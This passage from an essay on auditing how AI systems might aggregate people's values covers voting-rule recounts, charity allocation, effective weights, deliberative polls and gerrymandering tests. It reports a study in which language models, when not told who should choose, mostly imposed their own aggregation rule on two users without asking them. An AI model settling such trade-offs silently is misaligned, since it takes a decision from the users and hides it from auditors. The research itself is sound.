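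Part of this movement could come from the questions instead of the rules, because more than a third of people gave fine grades that contradicted their ranking. But this inconsistency can't explain all of it, since NEOS rises from sixth to second even between two rules that use only the rankings.

The winner also depended on which of people's answers the researchers counted. The People's Party came first in the votes, which were weighted to match the official result. When Darmann and Klamler counted the party that each person ranked first, the Greens led by 27.6% to 25.8%, because some people had voted tactically for a party they liked less. The same people gave both answers on the same day, and neither answer involves extrapolation. An auditor who wants to start from people's present values has to decide what counts as evidence of those values. The nine results also assume that people would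 have answered honestly under every rule, but in a real election some would have adapted their votes to the rule.

### How often rules disagree

*What difference does a voting rule make?* (Song, 2023) measured how often pairs of voting rules gave different outcomes on rankings from 115 local American elections and 1,022 German opinion surveys. Minimax and STAR, which adds up scores and then holds a runoff between the top two, differed in 0.39% of cases. Plurality, which picks the option with the most first choices, and approval voting differed in 24.41%.

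The figure is low because in every election and all but one of the surveys, some option beat each of the others head to head. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. Minimax, which ranks options by their worst head-to-head defeat, always picks it, and so do many other rules. These rules could therefore have disagreed about the winner in at most one of the 1,137 cases. Plurality doesn't always pick the Condorcet winner, because it counts only first choices. An option that most people like second best can therefore do well under approval voting and badly under plurality.

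Other datasets show the same pattern. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) assembled 7,582 sets of rankings and found that most have a Condorcet winner and that voting rules often pick the same option, although some datasets behave differently. The "voters" in these rankings are mostly events such as weeks of a tennis season or stages of the Tour de France, so the rankings are weak evidence about human values. Darmann and Klamler also cite a study of single-winner American elections by McCune and McCune (2022), which concluded that the choice among rules other than plurality rarely matters.

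This suggests that not every collective choice is an artefact of the rule. But a designer who could foresee both outcomes and was free to choose between plurality and approval could have changed the result in nearly a quarter of Song's cases. We also don't know whether the values of all humanity would contain anything like a Condorcet winner, since an AI acting for everyone might have to compare a vast number of possible futures rather than an election's short list of familiar candidates.

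### Dividing money among charities

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool called the Moral Parliament. As in Bostrom's model, delegates represent different moral views. They divide a budget, and the user chooses how to combine their judgements. One version covers four charities. MiracleFeet corrects club foot in children, another programme gives children drugs to prevent malaria, a third provides contraception, and Heifer International gives farm animals and training to poor families.

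In the first run, all the delegates used the moral weights of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. A rule that maximises the total value delegates see in the result gave Heifer International about 18% of the money. Its share fell when Rethink Priorities added an equal number of delegates who also cared about farmed animals. Letting each view spend its own share of the budget gave a similar result. Under maximin, which makes the least satisfied view as satisfied as possible, Heifer's share fell further because the delegates who care about animals rank it last.

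GiveWell's moral weights for deaths at different ages depend on choices about whose views to include and how much each should count. Donors' answers make up 60% of the weights, and one person's 2018 weights, used as a stand-in for the staff's, make up 10%. The remaining 30% comes from a standard measure of years of life lost, used partly as a stand-in for a survey of people like those the charities help. Some people in that survey valued saving lives enormously more than raising incomes. Rethink Priorities notes that taking the median answer would give these respondents hardly any influence, while other rules could give them much more. It also gives reasons to doubt that their answers express genuine and consistent preferences.

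The published scores can show how the combining rule changes which charity wins. Suppose the whole budget must go to one charity, and three of the five moral views in the tool have one delegate each. The table leaves out contraception, which comes last for all three.

| Moral view | MiracleFeet | Malaria drugs | Heifer International |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 1,299 | 1,106 | 826 |
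| Deaths weighted by years of life lost | 1,299 | 1,387 | 826 |
| Income worth ten times as much | 3,633 | 3,050 | 8,183 |
| Total | 6,231 | 5,543 | 9,835 |
| Total if each view's favourite scores 1 | 2.38 | 2.22 | 2.23 |

Adding up the scores gives the money to Heifer International, but a majority vote gives it to MiracleFeet. Two of the three delegates prefer MiracleFeet to Heifer, and two prefer it to the malaria drugs. Heifer has the highest total because the view that values income more highly produces larger numbers, so its single delegate outweighs the other two. If the scores are rescaled so that every view's favourite gets 1, that advantage disappears and MiracleFeet has the highest total. With all five views in the tool represented equally, MiracleFeet wins both by total score and by majority, since each view ranks it first or second.

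### Declared weight and effective weight

In the charity example, each view had one delegate, but one view dominated the total. Statisticians know this problem from the composite indicators discussed earlier. An ingredient's declared weight is the number the designers assign to it, and its effective weight is how closely the final score follows that ingredient. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, found that the two weights hardly ever matched in the six indices they studied.

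They measure effective weight with the first-order sensitivity index, but apply it to the components of the score instead of the designers' choices. In their example, a dean rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the three scores are unrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the average and the others for 1/9 each. (The paper gives 1/63 for each of the others, but the three shares must add up to 1.) The dean declared equal weights, but staff who publish a lot will nearly always rank highest.

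The dean can correct this by rescaling the scores to have equal variance, but correlation between them would still be a problem. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to both. The index is 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and only 0.23 for publications. (These add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration are correlated.) A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as research, even though the formula gives them equal weight.

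Real rankings show the same gap between declared and effective weights. The six measures in the 2008 Shanghai ranking of universities had declared weights of 10% or 20%, but their effective weights, rescaled to add up to 100%, were all between 14% and 19%. The *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking of the same year gave a declared weight of 20% to the ratio of teachers to students, its main measure of teaching, but the effective weight was about 9%. The opinions of academics and employers had a combined effective weight greater than their declared 50%.

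Designers can't always give each ingredient its intended importance by changing the declared weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would produce the importance designers said each ingredient should have. In most cases, some of those weights were negative, so no set of non-negative weights would have worked.

The effective weights describe a ranking as it stands, but an auditor has to change how the ranking is built to see how fragile it is. *Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) tested the Shanghai ranking and other popular university rankings by comparing many versions of the underlying model. It describes the rankings as politically influential but sensitive to the choice of indicators and to modelling decisions such as the weights and the type of average. Paruolo and colleagues warn, for example, that a government might merge universities just because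 a popular ranking rewards size.

An outside auditor can calculate effective weights without rerunning the procedure, using only the inputs and results for a large number of cases. A low effective weight for some group would be a reason to ask for more access.

### Equal weights for people

People's ratings can differ in spread and overlap just as the dean's scores do. Suppose three people grade two proposals from 0 to 10, and the one with the higher average wins. One person gives A a 10 and B a 0, and the other two each give A a 4 and B a 6. A wins by an average of 6 to 4, although two of the three prefer B and everyone's grades have equal weight. This result may be right if the first person feels much more strongly than the others, but if that person merely tends to use the whole scale, A won because of that habit.

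Correlation has a different effect when the average is taken over people instead of criteria. If two of three people tend to agree, the average will follow each of them more closely than it follows the third, just as the dean's average followed teaching and administration. But all three can move the average by the same amount. The two who agree get a favourable result more often because someone else wants the same thing. In the dean's second example, equal effective weights would require declared weights of 46% for publications and 27% each for the other two criteria. If the criteria were people, these weights would take away part of two people's votes because they agree with each other.

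An auditor should therefore treat spread and agreement as separate causes of high effective weight. To test the effect of spread, the auditor can put everyone's ratings on a common scale and rerun the procedure. High effective weight that comes from agreement is no reason to change anyone's weight, but it could be a reason to check who was included. If builders recruit people like themselves, the outcome will closely follow the builders' values even if each builder has only one vote. The auditor would need to add the missing people to reveal this, because changing the weights wouldn't.

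### Who gains when the weights change

Effective weights show how closely an outcome follows each person, but not how much better or worse off it makes them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to calculate that for AI systems. They describe person n's preferences as a list of numbers, θₙ, one for each feature of an outcome, such as a patient's expected years of life. A second list, ψ, summarises how far the system's decisions deliver each feature. To find out how much person n gains or loses compared with random decisions, they multiply the two lists item by item and add up the results, written θₙ · ψ. The designers then choose the system that maximises

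w₁(θ₁ · ψ) + … + w_N(θ_N · ψ),

where wₙ is the weight they give to person n's welfare.

In the simplest case, a system must answer a yes-or-no question. Yes is worth 3 to one person and −1 to each of two others. With equal weights of 1, yes totals 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the system answers yes, which favors the first person. If the two others' weights rise to 2 each, yes totals 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the system answers no, which favors them instead.

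Designers can have the same effect without changing the weights. Suppose they add a rule that nobody may do worse than under random decisions. Yes would hurt two people and no would hurt the third, so the system has to answer at random. A designer who gave the first two a weight of 1.5 each would also be indifferent between yes and no, since 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that limits on harm always act as extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the limit. The declared weights therefore no longer describe whom the system favours.

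The researchers applied several rules to real choices people made in four areas, but didn't vary the welfare weights. In one comparison, they set the system with the highest total welfare against random dictatorship, the lottery from the previous section. Random dictatorship produces less total welfare because it considers which option people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

| Area | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
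|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which AI answer is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems (whom to save in an accident) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%. The choice of rule matters less when more people agree. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features count in someone's favour but differed over how much they count. On trolley problems and AI answers, people often disagreed about whether a feature counts for or against, too.

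The loss under random dictatorship has no theoretical upper limit. It is largest when a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. None of these four datasets had that pattern. The participants were also judging kidneys, food, AI answers and accidents, so the data can't show how the rule would perform with the hostile people in Cederborg's scenario.

The data on AI answers come from 2,387 people. Without a limit on harm, some of them did worse than under random decisions, whichever rule the researchers used. With a limit, nobody fell below it, but average welfare declined as the limit became stricter. Most of that decline came from protecting a small number of people. Removing one of them from the dataset would make almost everyone else better off, so builders who wanted higher average scores would have an incentive to leave such people out.

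Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that developers can set weights without writing them down. Training a system on pooled comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same effect on welfare as picking a random evaluator for each question and following that person's choice. Evaluators who supply more comparisons therefore have more weight. Even if everyone supplies the same number, a person who pretends to have stronger preferences gains influence when evaluators' choices are somewhat random. This advantage disappears only as choices become completely consistent.

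These results assume that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of the features. When the researchers allowed for curved relationships, such as each extra year of life mattering less than the last, decisions based on the simpler assumption lost at most 4% of total welfare.

### When nobody has specified the rule

In all these recounts, the researchers chose the rules. People who ask an AI system to settle a disagreement may not realise that it needs a rule for combining their preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what happens when two users rate five options and ask for a single recommendation. In one example, the ratings were as follows.

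| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but the first user would hate it. Option D totals only 8, but neither user rates it below 4. A rule that maximises the total picks C, and a rule that protects the less satisfied user picks D.

Du gave 2,000 sets of ratings to three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Half the sets were random numbers, and half were real film ratings from pairs of people. Each model received each set three times, each time with different instructions about who should decide how to combine the ratings, for a total of 18,000 responses. In 1,200 of the sets, the two rules picked different options.

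On those sets, when the instructions didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases instead of asking the users how to weigh the ratings against each other. When the users said they wanted to choose the rule, the models almost never recommended an option. They explained which rule led to which result and asked the users to decide. When the users left the choice of rule to the models, the models recommended an option every time.

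When both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, even though they had been instructed to leave the choice to the users. These cases required no trade-off, so the choice of rule hardly mattered.

The models also settled the conflicts differently. The table shows how often each one recommended the option with the highest total. In nearly all other cases, they recommended the option that protected the less satisfied user.

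| Model | Random ratings, rule not mentioned | Film ratings, rule not mentioned | Random ratings, choice left to the model | Film ratings, choice left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which rule to use, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so lack of ability doesn't explain these differences. Without that instruction, their recommendations didn't follow a fixed rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the highest total much more often with random numbers than with film ratings. A developer who says a system "balances everyone's preferences" has therefore not told an auditor which rule it applies, and testing the system on one kind of question may not reveal what it does on another.

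The study covers a very small case of value aggregation, with two users, five options and exact ratings, and its film ratings came from people who weren't choosing anything together. But it does measure the variation between runs that can obscure an auditor's results. When Du repeated the same request on 250 of the sets with conflicting rules, the chosen option changed in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. If an auditor changes someone's weight and one recommendation in ten changes, the weight may have had no effect. The auditor therefore needs to repeat the unchanged request first and use how often the choice changes as a baseline.

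## Evidence on how far values are extrapolated

All the recounts above started from wishes people already had. Extrapolation replaces those wishes with the ones people would have after learning or thinking more. It can favour a faction and still pass every swap test, because it applies the same rule to everyone. To check it, an auditor has to find out how people's values change as they are extrapolated further, and studies of real people cover only the early stages.

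### What distance measures

Yudkowsky sorts extrapolated wishes into short, medium and long distance by how hard they would be to explain to your present self and how firm the steps towards them are. The time you would need to discover a wish is therefore a poor guide to its distance. A wish that would take you ten years to discover but only a minute to accept is at short distance.

What counts as a short or medium distance also depends on experience. Yudkowsky puts Fred's regret about wanting to kill Steve at medium distance, but suspects that people who routinely edited their own minds would call it short. Builders and auditors who disagree about what is normal could disagree about how far the same procedure extrapolates values.

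Yudkowsky thinks a wish should carry less weight the further it is extrapolated from people's present selves, and that "do this" should lose weight much faster than "don't". If there were an 80% chance that our incomprehensibly distant selves would prize cheesecake, he thinks that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

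Yudkowsky gives no formula for how wishes and objections weaken with distance. Suppose, for illustration, that with each step of distance a wish to act keeps half its weight and an objection keeps nine tenths. If 80% of people want something done and 20% object, support outweighs opposition by 0.40 to 0.18 after one step and by 0.20 to 0.16 after two. After three steps, opposition outweighs support by 0.15 to 0.10. But if a wish to act kept 60% of its weight at each step, support would still be greater after three, by 0.17 to 0.15. An auditor therefore has to vary the rates of weakening as well as the distance.

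Builders could also gain by choosing what counts as an objection. They could turn a wish that everyone follow one religion into an objection by phrasing it as a wish that nobody break its rules. Yudkowsky's partial answer is to look at how much of the future a wish leaves open. Ruling out a narrow range of futures takes much less agreement than steering into one. A ban on every way of life but one steers into a narrow range, however the builders phrase it. To apply this test, though, they must choose a way to measure how wide a range of futures is, and that choice needs auditing too.

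Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worries that these rules would make a flawed first design too hard to replace. He keeps them as ideas for a pleasant world, and would include them in the starting design only if they didn't interfere. A version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might therefore have no weakening rule.

### A distance that suits one side

Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers, described earlier, show how a faction could choose an extrapolation distance that favors its own views. By Yudkowsky's figure, only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so the programmers would probably lose a count of everyone's present wishes. They ask for medium-distance extrapolation because they expect to win there. They have no firm view about long distance and would let people's medium-distance selves decide whether to extrapolate further.

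The programmers' request for a medium extrapolation distance gives no Muslim a larger vote. It helps the programmers only if they are right that humanity would follow Islam at that distance. If everyone would become an atheist instead, their opponents get the outcome they want. Yudkowsky would sternly warn the programmers not to check whether humanity followed Islam, because they might be tempted to interfere if it didn't. Builders who choose a distance before anyone can see the results risk an outcome they oppose, but once they can see the results, they can try other distances until they get the outcome they want.

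An auditor can't learn much from the builders' sincerity, because people easily believe that others would agree with them if they understood more. A commenter on *CEV*, a blog post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, mocks this belief by sarcastically blaming disagreement with their ideology on deprived childhoods, missing maths or unchecked premises, all of which extrapolation will cure. Builders with opposite politics could each choose a medium extrapolation distance in good faith, expecting the result to favour their own side.

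### Do better-informed people agree?

If everyone's values converged when extrapolated, the builders' choice of how far to extrapolate would matter less, at least past the point of convergence. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to hope for this. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, which knowledge would settle. Others come from poor reasoning, or from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. He also expects opposing hatreds to cancel out and goodwill to add up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other would pull the outcome in opposite directions, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, would pull it the same way.

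*CEV* predicts the opposite: extrapolating further makes agreement harder, because extrapolation draws on people's ideals. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may behave much alike at the dinner table, since ideology is a poor predictor of whether someone is rude or kind. It is a better predictor of how they vote, and better still of what they would do with complete power over the universe. The post argues that most people's idea of paradise would be hell for the others. It suggests finding the shared wishes first and extrapolating only those.

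The order of extrapolating and averaging matters even in the invented population from earlier sections. The extrapolation rule there multiplied low support for option A by 1.5 and left the allies' high support unchanged, so extrapolating first gave an average of 0.54. Averaging first gives 0.39, which the rule then raises to 0.585. The builders would prefer to average first, which sounds more cautious.

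One commenter argues that people's grand visions differ because nobody has had to live in them. The AI would ask how a person would respond to a concrete situation if they foresaw what the AI foresees, which the commenter says would remove most of the fantasy. Another commenter expects people to compromise on shared goals, citing the growth of cooperation through history. Someone replies that CEV is an algorithm and will continue that trend only if its designers make it do so.

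Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that convergence is the right thing to look for. They reject the view that society has one hidden objective and that every dispute is at bottom a misunderstanding. They argue that societies have ways of resolving conflicts, and so work despite disagreements that nobody can argue away. They cite Yudkowsky for the view they oppose, which is a little unfair, since he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. If they are right, longer extrapolation won't resolve the disagreements a procedure faces, and more will depend on the procedure's default.

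Extrapolating even one person's values may also give different results depending on the order of his experiences. Suppose Fred will spend a year on a farm and a year in a laboratory that tests medicines on animals. The first year may shape how he sees the second, so he could finish with the same knowledge but different values if the order were reversed. To decide which version of Fred to follow, the designers need a standard for judging the routes. They can't pick the route that leads to the correct values, because this approach defines the correct values as the result of the route. They could ask the present Fred, but he may be undecided or mistaken about how he should change. If they ask an improved Fred, they must first decide how to improve him. His approval of the route afterwards isn't enough either, since a brainwashed Fred might approve of the brainwashing.

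Yudkowsky recognises part of this problem. He expects different possible future versions of Fred to design different AIs, and calls the resulting uncertainty about what Fred would want "spread". Where spread is large, he would leave options open. This is sensible, because many routes may still lead Fred to some of the same conclusions. If Fred ends up opposing torture whether he starts on the farm or in the laboratory, the AI can act on that and leave other questions open. But the designers still decide which routes to try, and therefore how much spread they find.

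Agreement between people doesn't remove this difficulty. Everyone could agree on one set of values after one course of education and on a different set after another. The builders would then control the outcome by choosing the course, and the unanimity would make their influence harder to see.

### What a weekend of discussion changes

Researchers can't observe medium-distance values directly, but they can give people information and time to talk, and see how their views change. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read balanced briefings, met in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts with opposing views. They privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. A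 control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of these, and 19 of the shifts were statistically significant, counting one proposal that both parties ended up favouring. The control group hardly moved. This supports the hope that informed people agree more, but most of the disagreement remained. Averaged over the 26 proposals, the gap between the parties in the published scores fell from 3.9 points before the weekend to 3.0 after it. On the 21 proposals that weren't so polarised at the start, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

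Republicans and Democrats sometimes moved in the same direction instead of meeting in the middle. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%, while Democrats, who already opposed the idea, became more opposed. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support fell from 15% to 5%.

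Suppose a collective decision procedure averages the two parties' mean scores and adopts any proposal that gets more than 5. Using the weekend's values instead of the earlier ones would change the decision on seven of the 26 proposals, each time from adoption to rejection.

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Party that prefers the new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 5.2 | 3.6 | Democrats |
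| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 5.6 | 3.9 | Democrats |
| Expand oil and gas production | 5.4 | 4.8 | Democrats |
| Require zero-carbon cars, trucks and buses | 5.1 | 4.6 | Republicans |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 5.8 | 4.5 | Republicans |
| Cover public university tuition for those who can't afford it | 5.1 | 4.6 | Republicans |
| Enrol people automatically in a more generous Medicare | 5.4 | 4.7 | Republicans |

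This recount gives the parties equal weight and ignores independents, and some of the averages were close to 5. Even so, it shows a limit on what a faction can gain from the choice of how far to extrapolate. If one distance applies to every proposal, the weekend helps Democrats on three and Republicans on four. A designer who chose the distance separately for each proposal could produce either party's preferred result on all seven. An auditor should therefore be wary of builders who extrapolate further on some questions than on others, and ask for a reason they gave before seeing the answers.

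The cause of the changes is harder to identify. Fishkin and colleagues report that earlier experiments of this kind found little or no change in people who only received information, so the discussion seems to matter. They also describe research in which discussion drives people apart, especially when most of the arguments people hear come from one side, and they designed the weekend to prevent this. The direction in which values move thus depends partly on who takes part and who writes the briefings, and an auditor would want to vary both.

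A weekend of deliberation is also very little extrapolation on Yudkowsky's scale. The participants changed their views after a few days of argument. Some of the effects later faded, although differences in voting intention remained more than a year afterwards. A change that fades may have been an effect of the event rather than a step towards what the person would want on reflection. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that such events measure the opinion the public would hold if it were better informed, and that participants can judge only the options the organisers offer. They argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. They would use such results to show possible directions, but would not make them binding.

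### AI moderators and simulated citizens

Longer or larger experiments would be expensive with human moderators. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 online event moderated by software. The software gave each speaker 45 seconds, prompted quiet participants, stepped in when someone was uncivil, and polled each group on whether it had covered the arguments. 962 people in 104 groups discussed climate and energy, and a control group of 661 did not.

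Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more willing to build new nuclear power stations. Most Republicans still resisted ending the use of oil and natural gas by 2050.

Builders who wanted strong climate policy would benefit from using the later values, but that doesn't make those values biased. The participants who were initially most sceptical of climate policy also became much more likely to accept factual statements about climate change, and people whose beliefs changed more tended to change their policy views more. If what they learned was true, their change is like Fred's when he finds out where the diamond is. Slanted briefings could produce the same curve, so the auditor has to examine what people learned as well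 as how far their views moved.

The weekend brought participants' opinions on policy closer together, but its effect on their voting preferences a year later depended on how important they considered climate. The researchers estimated that taking part made people who considered climate the most important issue 10% more likely to want Democratic control of Congress, and those who still thought it unimportant to their vote 23% less likely.

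In these discussions, the software ran the meeting and people formed their own opinions. Revel and Pénigaud describe newer methods, including the one in Google DeepMind's 2024 study of its "Habermas Machine", that draft statements for a group and predict how each member would rate them. These predictions extrapolate only a short distance because they concern what people would endorse now, and the auditor can check them by asking those people. If the system predicts that Fred will rate a statement highly and he rejects it, the prediction is wrong.

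A simulation of what Fred would think after years of study has no such check. Revel and Pénigaud also mention a 2025 proposal to simulate whole citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems. A language model playing an informed citizen may produce the conclusions informed people would reach, or it may drift towards views favoured by its training, and nobody can tell which from the output alone. Worse, if the builders trained the model, that training may favour views like their own, and every simulated citizen would then move towards those views for a reason unrelated to learning.

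An auditor could partly test the simulations against real deliberations. The auditor would give the model each participant's answers from before a deliberative weekend and ask it to predict their answers afterwards, using data that the model can't have seen in training. The model should at least do better than a guess that nobody changes. The changes in Dallas would be hard to reproduce by predicting a general drift, since people moved towards Democratic positions on immigration and away from them on several spending proposals. Accurate predictions for a weekend would still be little evidence that a simulated decade is accurate. The auditor could also repeat the simulation with models from different developers. If the same citizens end up with different values depending on the model, some of those values come from the model.

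### Plotting the outcome against distance

An auditor with access to the procedure can measure the effect of extrapolation distance directly. The auditor keeps inclusion, weights and default as the builders declared them, runs the procedure at a series of distances, and plots the outcome and the builder advantage at each one. The series should start at people's present values and continue past the builders' stopping point, since an awkward result may lie just beyond it.

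The table extends the invented population to seven distances. At distance 3, where the builders stop extrapolating, people have the same extrapolated values as before. The builders want A's score to be as high as possible, so here the outcome also measures builder advantage.

| Distance | 10 allies | 60 others | 30 remote people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (present values) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.390 |
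| 1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.420 |
| 3 (declared) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.534 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.470 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.400 |

The outcome rises by 0.015 at each of the first two steps and by 0.12 at the third, then falls almost to its starting value. The builders stopped right after the third step, at the distance that suits them best. An auditor who compared only present values with the declared ones would have seen a rise of 0.15 and might have assumed that further reflection would raise the outcome more.

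Before drawing conclusions, the auditor should check that the jump is real. Distance has no natural unit, so a steep but steady rise can look like a jump if the steps are too large. If running the procedure halfway between distances 2 and 3 gives an outcome near 0.48, that would suggest a slope, while an outcome still near 0.42 or already near 0.54 would suggest that a single change is responsible. The auditor should also try several routes to each distance, such as presenting the same lessons in a different order. If the jump appears on only one route, the builders need to explain their choice of route as well as distance.

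A jump does not always indicate a problem. Fred's preference switches from box A to box B the moment he learns where the diamond is, and stopping the extrapolation just before that would be absurd. The auditor should find out which lesson causes the jump, remove it, and run the procedure again. Stopping after that lesson is reasonable if it is a fact that outsiders can confirm, but the builders need to do more to justify stopping there if it is a moral argument that the allies wrote.

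The fall after distance 4 also needs explaining. Something in the later lessons makes even the allies less keen on A, and the builders leave it out by stopping where they do. They might reply that distance 5 is too far for present people to accept, which is a respectable reason by Yudkowsky's scale. The auditor can test this by describing the results at distances 3 and 5 to real people, with the reasons for each, and counting how many accept each result. If about as many accept the result at distance 5 as at distance 3, the builders' reason fails.

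The default can make the decision change even when the score barely moves. Suppose again that A stands unless average support for the other side reaches 60%, so A loses only if the score is 0.4 or lower. A then loses at distance 0, wins from distance 1 to distance 5, and loses again at distance 6. The step from distance 0 to distance 1 changes the decision, although it moves the score by only 0.015, while the large jump in the score at distance 3 doesn't change it. The auditor should therefore plot the decision as well as the score.

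Even a jump that favours the builders is weak evidence about their motives, because with seven distances the outlier rank can't be lower than one in seven, or 14%. The evidence would be stronger if the same distance also came just after favourable jumps on many unrelated questions. In the American recount, using one distance for all proposals gave each party both wins and losses, and an honest choice may well produce a similar mixture. But political opinions tend to be correlated, so ten questions about immigration shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

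For a real population, the near end of the plot could come from surveys and deliberations, but the far end would have to come from a simulation. A jump where the method changes may reflect only that change, so the auditor should use both methods at some of the near distances and compare the results. But an error that the simulation makes at every distance may not produce a jump.

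## Audits of deployed systems whose designers had a stake

State legislators draw the districts that elect their party's candidates, the World Bank ranked the governments that own it, and AI companies supply models to a leaderboard on which they compete. None of these procedures extrapolates anyone's values, but in each case outsiders asked whether someone had shaped the procedure to suit an interest, and tested this by changing the choices built into it.

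### Electoral maps

In US House elections, every vote counts once and every district elects one member. Whoever draws the districts can still move seats between parties, for instance by packing one party's voters into a few districts where it wins by far more than it needs. In Pennsylvania in 2012, Democrats won five seats with 50.2% of the vote, and Republicans won 13 seats with 48.8%.

A lopsided election result doesn't prove that anyone rigged the district map. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, note that Democrats often live close together in cities and can lose seats as a result, even when nobody intends it. The effect varies from state to state, so the fair comparison is with other possible maps of the same state. *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026) describes the usual approach, the ensemble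 method, in which researchers draw a large sample of reasonable maps and rank the official one against them to see whether it is an outlier.

Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, explain how a computer draws the maps:

1. Start with a map that meets the rules, such as equal populations, connected districts and reasonably compact shapes.
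2. Merge two neighbouring districts, chosen at random.
3. Link all the precincts in the merged area into a network without loops, and cut one link to make two new districts.
4. Keep the new map if it meets the rules. Otherwise, try another network.
5. Repeat many times, recount a past election under each map, and see where the official map falls.

The weak point is the sample. A state has more possible maps than the universe has atoms, each new map resembles the last one, and nobody knows how long the computer must run before the sample is representative. Chikina and colleagues found a test that doesn't need a representative sample. It starts from the official map and takes a random walk, moving one precinct at a time across a district boundary. If the official map is among the most biased share ε of the maps on the walk, the result is significant at

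p = √(2ε).

Here p is the highest probability that such a result could have if the official map were drawn at random from all valid maps. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the map must be among the most biased 0.125% of maps on its walk.

The proof relies on the walk being reversible, meaning it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. Suppose a walk of k steps starts from a random valid map, and let q be the probability that the starting map is the single most biased one on the walk. The steps before and after any map on the walk behave like two independent walks starting from that map, so it is the most biased on the whole walk with probability at least q². The walk has k + 1 positions and at most one can hold the most biased map, so (k + 1)q² ≤ 1, and q can't exceed 1/√(k + 1).

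The theorem uses a square root because the maps on a walk resemble one another. By one measure, Pennsylvania's map was the most extreme of more than a trillion maps on its walk. If the maps had been independent draws, the chance of this would have been less than one in a trillion. The theorem gives about one in a million, which is still strong evidence.

For this test, Chikina and colleagues divided Pennsylvania into about 9,000 precincts and required 18 connected districts without holes, with nearly equal populations and compact shapes. They measured bias by how much the Democratic share varied between districts, which rises when mapmakers pack voters into a few districts, and by the gap between the median and average district shares. They tried four definitions of compactness because the official map contained a few very contorted districts, and a limit loose enough to allow those districts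 would let all 18 be as contorted. The p-values ranged from about 0.00025 to 0.0000008. *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map* (2017) used the same test on Wisconsin's map and found p-values between 0.0002 and 0.0008.

The auditors could work from public data on votes and boundaries, without anyone's cooperation. They showed that Pennsylvania's map was very unlikely to be a random draw from the valid ones. They couldn't say how many seats each party would win under a typical map, because even after a trillion steps several districts were still near their starting positions. The result also isn't evidence of a particular motive, since legislators never draw maps at random and a map that protects incumbents of both parties might also be an outlier.

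The measure of bias matters too. Clark and colleagues generated deliberately biased maps of North Carolina and checked how often a later version of the test missed them. The favoured party, the election year and the length of the walk made little difference to how often the test caught them, but the choice of measure made a large difference. An auditor of value aggregation must also choose how to measure builder advantage, and with less guidance, since political parties at least agree that they want seats.

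### Which maps count as reasonable

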